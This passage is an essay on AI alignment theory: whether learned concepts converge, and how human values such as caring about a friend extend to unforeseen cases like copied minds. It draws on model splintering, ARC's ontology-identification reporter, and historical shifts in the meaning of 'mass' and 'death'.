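The most recent of these studies, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), attributes much of the conflict to differences in how strict the tests are. Suppose one model places three items at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a fourth, and another places them at 1, 4 and 9. The order of the neighbours is the same in both models, but the distances differ, so the pair can pass a test of order and fail a stricter test of distance. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by the networks joined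 an item to its nearest neighbour, so the test based on shared links adds little to the evidence from neighbours. They also showed that correcting for chance can reverse a trend. In one family of language models, it changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85. They consider global convergence an open question.

Agreement also has causes other than the structure of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models with random settings scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Part of the similarity must therefore come from the models' shared design. Trained models also learn from overlapping collections of human writing, and people chose the pictures and wrote the captions, so the models don't discover concepts such as trees as independently as an alien would.

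*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but asks what the models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity alone cannot answer this, because it does not determine what a representation is about. Two learners can agree because they have made the same mistake, like people who take Boghossian's horse-like cow for a horse.

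### Friendship, honesty and chairs

Even if every learner had the same concept of a car, people might value things that fall outside the shared patterns. Gretta Duleba's *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) points out that work on natural latents repeatedly uses gases, biased coins, dogs and trees as examples, and very rarely discusses friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. Duleba proposes testing the mathematics on a list of examples that starts with balls, oranges and a container of gas, moves on to dogs, and ends with monogamy and consciousness. The list also includes individuals, such as a ball called Bluey and a dog called Fido. Individuals matter for the wish about the friend because it concerns one person, not friends in general.

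The post proposes a programme of work but does not yet construct latent variables for these examples, and its readers raised some awkward cases. One doubted that "chair" is a natural abstraction. Stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats have little in common physically. We group them because one person can sit on them, so an intelligent octopus might have no use for the category.

Another reader proposed honesty. An ant trap tricks ants into carrying poison home as food, yet few people would call the person who sets it dishonest. Perhaps honesty applies only between creatures that communicate, or perhaps calling an act dishonest already implies that the deception is bad. In the second case, a modeller who did not share people's values could learn which acts they call dishonest, but would have no independent reason to group them together.

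Duleba accepts that agents with different senses and goals will form different concepts, but hopes that some concepts are useful enough for nearly all agents to acquire. The evidence on abstract concepts is limited and mixed. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the kinds of association that people and language models have with such concepts. Different people's answers correlated at about 0.92, while the best models' answers correlated with people's at only about 0.37. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled humans, so learners can converge on a pattern that differs from the human one.

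*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) is somewhat more encouraging. It found that much the same features of a model, including training to follow instructions, predicted closeness to human judgements for concrete concepts and for 213 emotion words, such as "love", "dread" and "rage". But in a study of 40 words, *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that agreement depended critically on whether words were concrete or abstract. Overall agreement between two learners could therefore reflect that division and hide disagreement about finer distinctions, such as what separates friendship from loyalty.

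Wentworth estimates in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that there is about a 10–20% chance that the natural abstraction hypothesis is badly wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, replied that he would not be surprised to find a concept of electrons in an artificial mind, but that human values are different because they are *reflective*, meaning that the boundaries of the concepts depend on facts about the thinker. For example, what counts as "easy to understand" depends on whose mind is doing the understanding. An alien mind might have no notion of effort, and so no such category.

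Many of the things people value seem to be reflective in this sense. People care about whether they are happy or in pain, and about having some control over their own futures. A participant in the discussion contrasted these values with the goal of a robot that only wants less blue in the world. That goal involves the robot itself only if the robot is blue.

But human minds are also part of the world, and anyone who wants to predict what people do has a reason to model them. Wentworth answered Yudkowsky along these lines in the discussion of the post. A concept such as "easy for a human to understand" might be natural for any mind that models humans, even if that mind never applied a similar concept to itself. On this view, an alien could find human happiness in the world by studying humans, just as it could find trees.

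This is probably the best hope for including values among the shared patterns, though a modeller might not need the concepts themselves. Wentworth imagines a machine that predicts everything by simulating quantum fields. By simulating people too, it could work out what they would say about any case without using a concept of happiness. Another participant thought this would be good enough, since the machine could always predict whether a person would call something happy. But the machine would also correctly predict people's mistakes, such as the person in World B calling the friend happy.

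Even a modeller that used human concepts would have to decide which of them express a person's values. People's stated values often differ from what they pursue, and a good predictor of human behaviour would need to represent both. One commenter compared people to a thermostat, which we can describe as wanting a certain temperature in its sensor, in the room or in the whole world. All three descriptions fit its behaviour in an ordinary house, and they differ only in what would count as success if somebody held a match to the sensor.

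## Whether existing values settle cases nobody foresaw

Holding a match to a thermostat's sensor makes the sensor hotter than the room, though the two are normally about the same temperature. World D similarly separates things that the wish for a distant friend to be happy could be about. Until now every friend has had one body, one set of memories and one mood at a time, so nobody has had to say which of these the wish was about. In D the friend may exist as a thousand copies, 997 of them content and three miserable, or may have merged with a stranger into a mind that remembers both lives.

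The person's existing values might already settle D, just as the definition of a prime number already settles whether 247 is prime. Or extending the wish to copies and mergers might be a new value judgement, which nobody could discover by studying the old values. Or there might be no answer that the person could accept.

### Asking why the friend matters

If the verdict already exists, there should be some way to find it. A participant in the discussion of Dai's 2012 post suggested that when a concept you value could translate into physics in several ways, you could ask why you care about it, and keep asking until you reach something with only one translation. If several translations remained, you would choose between them using your other values, such as a liking for elegance.

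This can work. Suppose someone who collects diamonds learns about carbon-14. If the collector likes diamonds because they last, a carbon-14 diamond is a poor one, since half its atoms will decay in about 5,700 years. Similarly, the person in D might realise that they never wanted anyone with the friend's feelings to suffer. Then the three miserable copies matter, however many contented ones exist. If they mainly wanted to see the friend again, one contented copy might be enough.

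Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Go west, young man!*, describes a case where the reason is harder to recover. A dying parent gives you an old map and a compass and tells you to go west. The map is incomplete, the compass's west is not quite geographical west, and neither of you knows that the world is round. The instruction is clear at first but becomes less clear as you approach the edge of the map.

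One commenter listed three things the parent might have meant. If the aim was to travel as far westward as possible, you should board a space station that orbits westward. If it was to be as far west as possible, you have to decide where the map's western edge lies and settle just inside it. If the parent knew of a pot of gold a few miles away, you should stop when you reach it. The commenter pointed out that "go west" fits all three aims, so you need to know why the parent said it. The reply was that most moral preferences are just as underdefined once the interpretations behind them lead to different choices.

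I think the reply is right about many cases, including D. The parent may have wanted adventure, distance and wealth for the child and never had a reason to rank them. People also care about their friends for several reasons, so asking why the friend matters will settle D only if one of those reasons was already more important than the others.

### Redrawing a category

Arbital argues that redrawing the boundary of a valued category means answering a moral question, even if it looks like tidying up definitions. The diamond-maximising agent faces such a question when it learns about neutrons. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. While the agent thought of carbon atoms as indivisible, it had no reason to care how many neutrons they had. Now it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts towards its goal.

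The corresponding human question is whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning whether we should care a great deal about chimpanzees. People are used to valuing whole human minds, and chimpanzees have only some of the parts. They can plan and perhaps empathise, but they have a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. Even if we all agree on these facts, anyone who redefines "person" as a certain arrangement of brain regions and abilities is deciding how much chimpanzees matter, because the definition will include or exclude them.

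Arbital suggests that the problem may also have a purely formal part, which we could separate from the moral part. If carbon had only one isotope, an agent would still have to work out that carbon atoms are the ones with six protons in the nucleus, but it would face no borderline cases. In the friend example, the formal part is recognising an ordinary friend in a description of particles, and World D adds the moral part.

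### When a rough map comes apart

Armstrong thinks that people usually acquire preferences by exploring their surroundings, making a mental map and coming to care strongly about the concepts on it. When the map no longer fits, they try to extend the concepts. For example, a child may learn that sick people deserve sympathy, using a map that divides people into healthy, mildly sick and very sick. As an adult, they then have to decide whether the principle covers obesity.

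The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander recommends breaking the concept of disease into parts and asking, for instance, whether blaming people for a condition makes it less common. Armstrong finds this compelling but notes that it replaces one principle with another. Most people learned that the sick deserve sympathy, not that it is wrong to shame anybody when shaming does no good. Somebody who replaces the first principle with the second gives up part of what they used to value. That may be worth doing, but they should notice the loss. A commenter disagrees, saying that the old value has only been broken down into more basic ones.

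Armstrong later gave the general phenomenon the name *model splintering*. Suppose a new model is more detailed than the old one, and let q translate its descriptions back into the old, rougher ones, much as φ did for de Blanc's agent. If R is the old scoring rule, an acceptable new rule R* must agree with it on familiar cases:

R*(e) = R(q(e))

The old rule splinters if two natural versions of R* disagree about cases that might really arise, or if no natural version exists. Learning more does not always cause this. If the person learns the friend's blood group, the model has a new detail, but the wish is as clear as before.

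Copying causes it. Each rule below scores a single happy friend as 1 and a single miserable friend as −1, so the rules all agree about worlds A and B.

| Rule | One happy friend | World D with a thousand copies |
|---|---|---|
| Add up every copy | 1 | 994 |
| Add up the copies, counting identical ones once | 1 | −2 |
| Take the average over all copies | 1 | 0.994 |
| Take the score of the worst-off copy | 1 | −1 |

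Armstrong calls a rule "natural" if, roughly, it is simple to define and stays close to the original rule in the cases the original covered. These terms are vague, but making them precise would probably not help here, because all four rules are simple and match the original exactly in those cases.

Armstrong accepts that some of these questions have no existing answer. Happy people today usually have a sense of identity and a continuous stream of experience, but nobody has had to decide whether a mind without either could be happy. Armstrong thinks people will have to choose an answer rather than solve a well-defined problem. Some choices would still be clearly wrong, such as counting statues of happy people as happy. So some new value judgements can be better than others by people's existing standards, even if those standards don't single out one as best.

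### Duties to ghosts

Sometimes nothing in the new map corresponds to what a person valued. Wentworth asked what a helpful AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts if ghosts don't exist. In a follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, Demski observes that this case seems harmless at first, because if ghosts don't exist, none are unhappy.

Demski therefore changes the example. You and almost everyone you know now try to keep the ghosts of your ancestors happy, and you explain honesty, diligence and not murdering your relatives as ways of doing so. Then you learn that there are no ghosts. An observer who knew you well enough could predict how you would react, and might treat the prediction as a statement of your values. So Demski adds that you don't trust your own reaction. You know that you would eventually find something to believe and something to do, but you doubt that it would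 be good.

Demski describes three ways you might respond. You might drop the explanations but keep the values, and still think lying is wrong. You might drop every value you had explained by appealing to ghosts, which would leave physical pleasure, beauty and some kinds of dancing but little concern for truth or family. Or you might try to work out which values you would have developed anyway and which the belief in ghosts had distorted. Composition can describe whichever response your brain produces, but the difficulty arises later, when you criticise that response.

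One commenter replied that most of a person's values probably don't depend on ghosts. Someone who stops believing in ghosts will keep protecting their family, because whatever makes them do so never depended on that belief. The commenter agreed that one could invent a mind with nearly all its values dependent on one mistaken belief, but did not find this possibility very worrying. Another noted that people who light incense for ghosts may also do it to fit in, or because they like incense. If there are no ghosts, we may learn something about what these people value from their other reasons.

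This is a good reply about ghosts, and it fits what usually happens when people lose their faith. It is less reassuring about World D, because so many values assume that minds don't divide or merge. A participant in the discussion of Dai's post used the example of giving everybody's views equal weight. If one of a hundred voters makes 150 copies of themselves, the copies can outvote the other 99 people. We could deny the copies a vote, but then 150 thinking adults would have no say. Promises, punishment and inheritance raise similar problems. Someone unsure about copied friends could not simply fall back on the rest of their values, as the former believer in ghosts could, because many of those values would be unclear for the same reason.

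### No acceptable answer, or too many

Dai takes seriously the possibility that no translation of human values into a better ontology would be acceptable. Evolution shaped us without much foresight or regard for our welfare, so people may be able to do no better than the robot that crashed. Many people would also reject a translation that rested on a morally arbitrary choice, and there may be no sufficiently principled way to translate models of the world that evolution put together piecemeal. Feelings of meaninglessness would then be justified, though Dai allows that it may be too early to have them.

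A commenter answered that the problem has too many solutions rather than too few. If we require only that the translated values make the robot collect coins in an ordinary house, as it did before, a huge number of utility functions qualify. Adding requirements narrows the range, but the commenter saw no reason to expect that this would at some point leave no solutions, unless we also required the translation to be unique.

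Both could be right, since they apply different standards. All four rules for scoring D match the person's judgements of ordinary cases, so if that is enough, there are at least four solutions. If the person will accept a rule only when nothing about its selection is arbitrary, there may be no solution. Dai's conclusion depends on how much arbitrariness people can tolerate, and they already tolerate a fair amount. For example, most people accept that there has to be a legal voting age, though few think that anyone becomes fit to vote at exactly 18.

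Conflicting values alone don't make the set of solutions empty either. If one part of a utility function rises with the amount of blue in the world and another falls, the two partly or completely cancel out, and the agent can still act on the total.

Another participant accepted a limited version of Dai's view. They were happy to be an old-fashioned humanist about the people of 2012, and thought that reflection and bargaining could produce workable rules on euthanasia, abortion and animals. But they believed that morality would break down once minds could run on any hardware, and that it would then be meaningless to ask what people ought to do. This seems too strong, because if one of the three miserable copies begged for help, its plea would hardly be meaningless just because it was a copy.

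People may also stop asking the question without ever answering it. One hypothesis in the same discussion was that preferences and ontology develop together in youth, and that preferences then become harder to change. Under this hypothesis, when older people's ontology changes, they tend to patch their preferences instead of properly revising them. Children who grew up among copied minds might have firm views about them. We could learn from those views what the children valued, but not what the person who made the original wish had wanted.

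### Whether every case needs an answer

A rule for extending values would be much easier to find if it could leave some cases undecided. Part of the disagreement about *automated ontology identification* is over whether such a rule can do so. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, asked how people might learn what an AI system knows when it represents the world in an unfamiliar way. In its main example, one program predicts what the cameras in a vault will show if a plan goes ahead. A second program, the *reporter*, reads the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can check the reporter's answers only in easy cases.

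*Implications of automated ontology identification* considers a method for building reporters that never say "yes" when the true answer is "no", and that correctly say "yes" in at least one case people could not have judged. One could then add the new cases to the easy ones and repeat the process. If a suitable predictor can always be found, the process cannot stop until it has answered every case.

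The post offers this as a reason to doubt that such a method exists. Some remote cases would require people to adjust their concepts, and how they do so depends on their goals. For example, the organisers of a paragliding event had divided pilots into licensed and unlicensed. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could sensibly have revised the categories in more than one way, and they chose one that suited their purposes. A method given only factual answers to easy questions would have no information about those purposes.

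The method also could not avoid the difficulty by stopping before it reached such cases, because knowing when to stop depends on values too. Suppose a robotic surgeon turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The organs all work, but the dog can no longer digest any food on Earth and will starve. A mirror-image diamond is as good as the original. Moving or rotating either one does no harm. A system would have to know what people want from dogs and diamonds to recognize that mirroring is acceptable for the diamond but not for the dog.

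One commenter saw no reason the true answer had to be defined for every case. The reporter could answer the easy questions and some hard ones, and say "ambiguous" to the rest. An agent searching for a plan that keeps the diamond safe could then choose one that gets a clear "yes". It wouldn't need to determine whether a diamond taken apart and rebuilt molecule by molecule was still the same diamond.

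Others suggested ways to recognise the ambiguous cases. If every pilot in the examples was either both licensed and experienced or neither, a system could detect that the foreign pilot had a new combination of features, and decline to answer. It would still need a way to tell which features matter. If all the inexperienced pilots happened to be called John, Sarah or Kelly, the system would have to disregard the names.

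The repeated process is doubtful too, because it treats the reporter's own answers as being as reliable as the original examples. If each round independently had a 99% chance of adding no mistakes, the chance of having none after 100 rounds would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. One commenter proposed becoming less confident as the cases became less familiar, and the person who replied accepted this as a good answer.

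These objections weaken the case that a reporter needs a complete account of what people value to be useful. The dog still poses a problem, since a system with no information about mirror-image molecules may answer "yes" when it should have answered "ambiguous". Refusing to approve any mirrored object would protect the dog but also rule out harmless plans for diamonds. However, a system does not need to locate the exact point where its answers become unreliable if it can stop well short of that point and remain useful.

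### Acting where values are undefined

An agent can often avoid cases that its values don't settle. Armstrong points out that people don't have to work out how to treat a race of willing slaves if nobody ever creates one. Similarly, an agent acting on the person's wish could choose not to copy the friend. Even without knowing how good D would be, the person can see that a world with one happy friend raises fewer questions.

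The agent could also ask people how its values apply to an unforeseen case. But Arbital warns that identifying whom to ask may run into the same trouble, because an agent whose instructions define its programmers as things made of carbon atoms might find only quantum fields. Asking also helps only if somebody knows the answer. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but have not expressed from those that are fundamentally undefined. If a preference is undefined, a person asked about it may be forming it as they answer.

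If D has already come about, the agent can look for actions that every reasonable extension of the wish supports. Suppose it could cure one of the three miserable copies, which would then be content but still differ from the other contented ones. The scores, in the order of the table, would change from 994, −2, 0.994 and −1 to 996, 0, 0.996 and −1. The score rises under three of the rules and stays the same under the fourth, so the agent can go ahead without choosing between them.

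The rules conflict on other actions. Suppose the only way to cure all three is to shut down 996 of the identical contented copies and use their computers. That would leave four contented minds, all different. Adding up every copy gives 4 instead of 994, so the plan makes things worse under that rule. It makes things better under the other three, which give 4 instead of −2, 1 instead of 0.994, and 1 instead of −1. An agent should probably not decide by counting how many rules favor the plan, because listing more rules could change the result. Unless the person has decided what the wish means for copies, the cautious course is to keep everybody running and look for another cure.

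Caution is not always possible, because leaving things alone can also mean choosing between the candidates. People have already had to extend the words "mass" and "death" to cases that earlier users did not foresee.

### Mass after relativity

In Newton's physics, a body's mass is the same for every observer, and its momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity. Relativity implies that no quantity has both properties. *Proper mass* is the same for every observer. *Relativistic mass* gives the right momentum when multiplied by velocity, but it increases with speed:

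M = m / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here m is the proper mass, v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. A body with a proper mass of 1 kg moving at 0.6c has a relativistic mass of 1/0.8 = 1.25 kg. At 30 metres per second, about the speed of a car on a motorway, the two masses differ by about five parts in a thousand trillion, a difference too small for any measurement available to Newton to detect.

The philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973 that there is no fact of the matter about whether Newton was talking about proper mass or relativistic mass. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises this view, "mass" as Newtonians used it partially referred to both quantities. For Field, a Newtonian sentence is true if it is true on both readings and false if it is false on both. "The Earth has more mass than the Moon" is therefore true. "A body's mass is the same for every observer" is true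 of proper mass but false of relativistic mass, so it is neither true nor false.

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, held that Newton's and Einstein's words for mass refer to different things, because Newtonian mass is conserved while Einstein's can be converted into energy. Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, replies that a change of theory shifts what a word refers to only if another suitable referent lies close by. If a bag of 5-gram coins weighs 51 grams, we conclude that it holds ten coins, since there is no such thing as 10.2 coins. Similarly, an old term can keep its referent despite considerable errors in the theory around it if nothing else fits better. On this view, "mass" is a hard case because it had at least two good candidate referents that were almost indistinguishable at everyday speeds.

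We might still use a general theory of reference to choose between them, but philosophers disagree about what that theory should be. Papineau (1996) writes in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that nothing seems to determine which of a theory's assumptions belong to the definition of its terms. He thinks this imprecision is normally harmless because it seldom leaves it unclear what a term refers to. Brigandt (2005), in *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change*, uses an example from biology to argue that a term's causal connection to the world does not fully determine its reference, and that adding descriptions does not give a satisfactory account either. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, defends a combination of the two, in which a causal description can remain exactly true when the theory changes if it mentions the relevant experimental conditions. For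 "mass", a description such as "whatever makes slow bodies hard to accelerate" would fit both candidates about equally well.

Physicists settled the matter gradually, mostly for convenience. Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, reports that relativistic mass had been losing favor for about fifteen years, and that its opponents called proper mass "mass". Brown attributes the change to journal articles and the habits of particle physicists. The debate was over which definition was more logical and less confusing for beginners, not what Newton had meant. Einstein, who had defined two velocity-dependent masses in 1905, later wrote in a letter that it was not proper to speak of the relativistic mass of a moving body. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, calls a common English translation of the letter misleading, partly because it has "instead of" where the German means "besides".

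Prior usage of "mass" reduced the candidates to a few but did not settle which one it meant. The choice made little difference to physicists, because anybody who knows a body's speed can convert between rest mass and relativistic mass, and physicists who use different definitions will predict the same collisions. If "my friend" partially refers to all thousand copies in D, then "my friend grew up in the same town as me" may be true, since all the copies have the same past. "My friend is happy" is neither true nor false, because it is true of 997 copies and false of three. Unlike the physicists, the person cannot choose a reading for convenience, because one reading may lead them to help the three miserable copies and another to ignore them.

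### Death after ventilators

Before mechanical ventilators came into wide use in the 1950s, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain function stopped within minutes of one another. Doctors could treat the loss of any one as a sign of death, and seldom had to ask which loss was death itself. With a ventilator moving air through the lungs, a patient's heart could keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working.

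In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. It gave two reasons. Keeping such patients on ventilators placed a heavy burden on them, their families, the hospitals and other people who needed the beds. Outdated criteria could also lead to controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. Both reasons concern the consequences of changing the criterion, so neither is evidence that people had always meant the loss of brain function when they spoke of death.

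In 1981 a US President's Commission gave a different justification, arguing that the heart and lungs had mattered all along because they showed whether the body was still functioning as an integrated whole. The brain coordinates that functioning, the Commission said, and a ventilator hides the loss of that coordination. It proposed a model law under which a person is dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem. If its argument was right, the old concept of death already covered patients who had irreversibly lost all brain function, and doctors had only found a better way to apply it.

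Later cases made this harder to believe. In December 2013 doctors in California declared a 13-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead by the brain criterion. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law does not let doctors use that criterion against a patient's religious beliefs. On the ventilator her body grew and went through puberty, which seem to require a good deal of integrated functioning. She received a second death certificate in 2018. The President's Council on Bioethics had already accepted in 2008 that the argument from integration was inadequate. It kept the same criterion but argued instead that a living organism must interact with its surroundings through consciousness or its own drive to breathe. The criterion remained after its original justification was abandoned, as one might expect if people had chosen it partly for its consequences.

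The way people used the word "dead" before ventilators settled some cases. Anybody would have called a decapitated person dead, and a patient who was unconscious but breathing unaided alive. The 1981 law is consistent with both judgements, and the second helps to explain why proposals to count the permanent loss of consciousness as death have made little progress. But nobody had yet seen a warm body with a beating heart and a brain that had permanently stopped working, and the old uses of "dead" supported more than one answer about such a patient. Hospitals had to decide anyway, because waiting for agreement meant keeping the patient on the ventilator.

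The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model legislation for the American states, began work on a revision in 2021. Its members and advisers disagreed about whether "irreversible" should become "permanent", and whether families should be able to object to use of the brain criterion. They also disagreed about the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that regulates hormones and can keep working in patients who meet the usual tests for brain death. The Commission stopped work in September 2023 without a consensus. Most states still use the 1981 wording or something close to it, and doctors continue to declare some patients dead while the hypothalamus is working.
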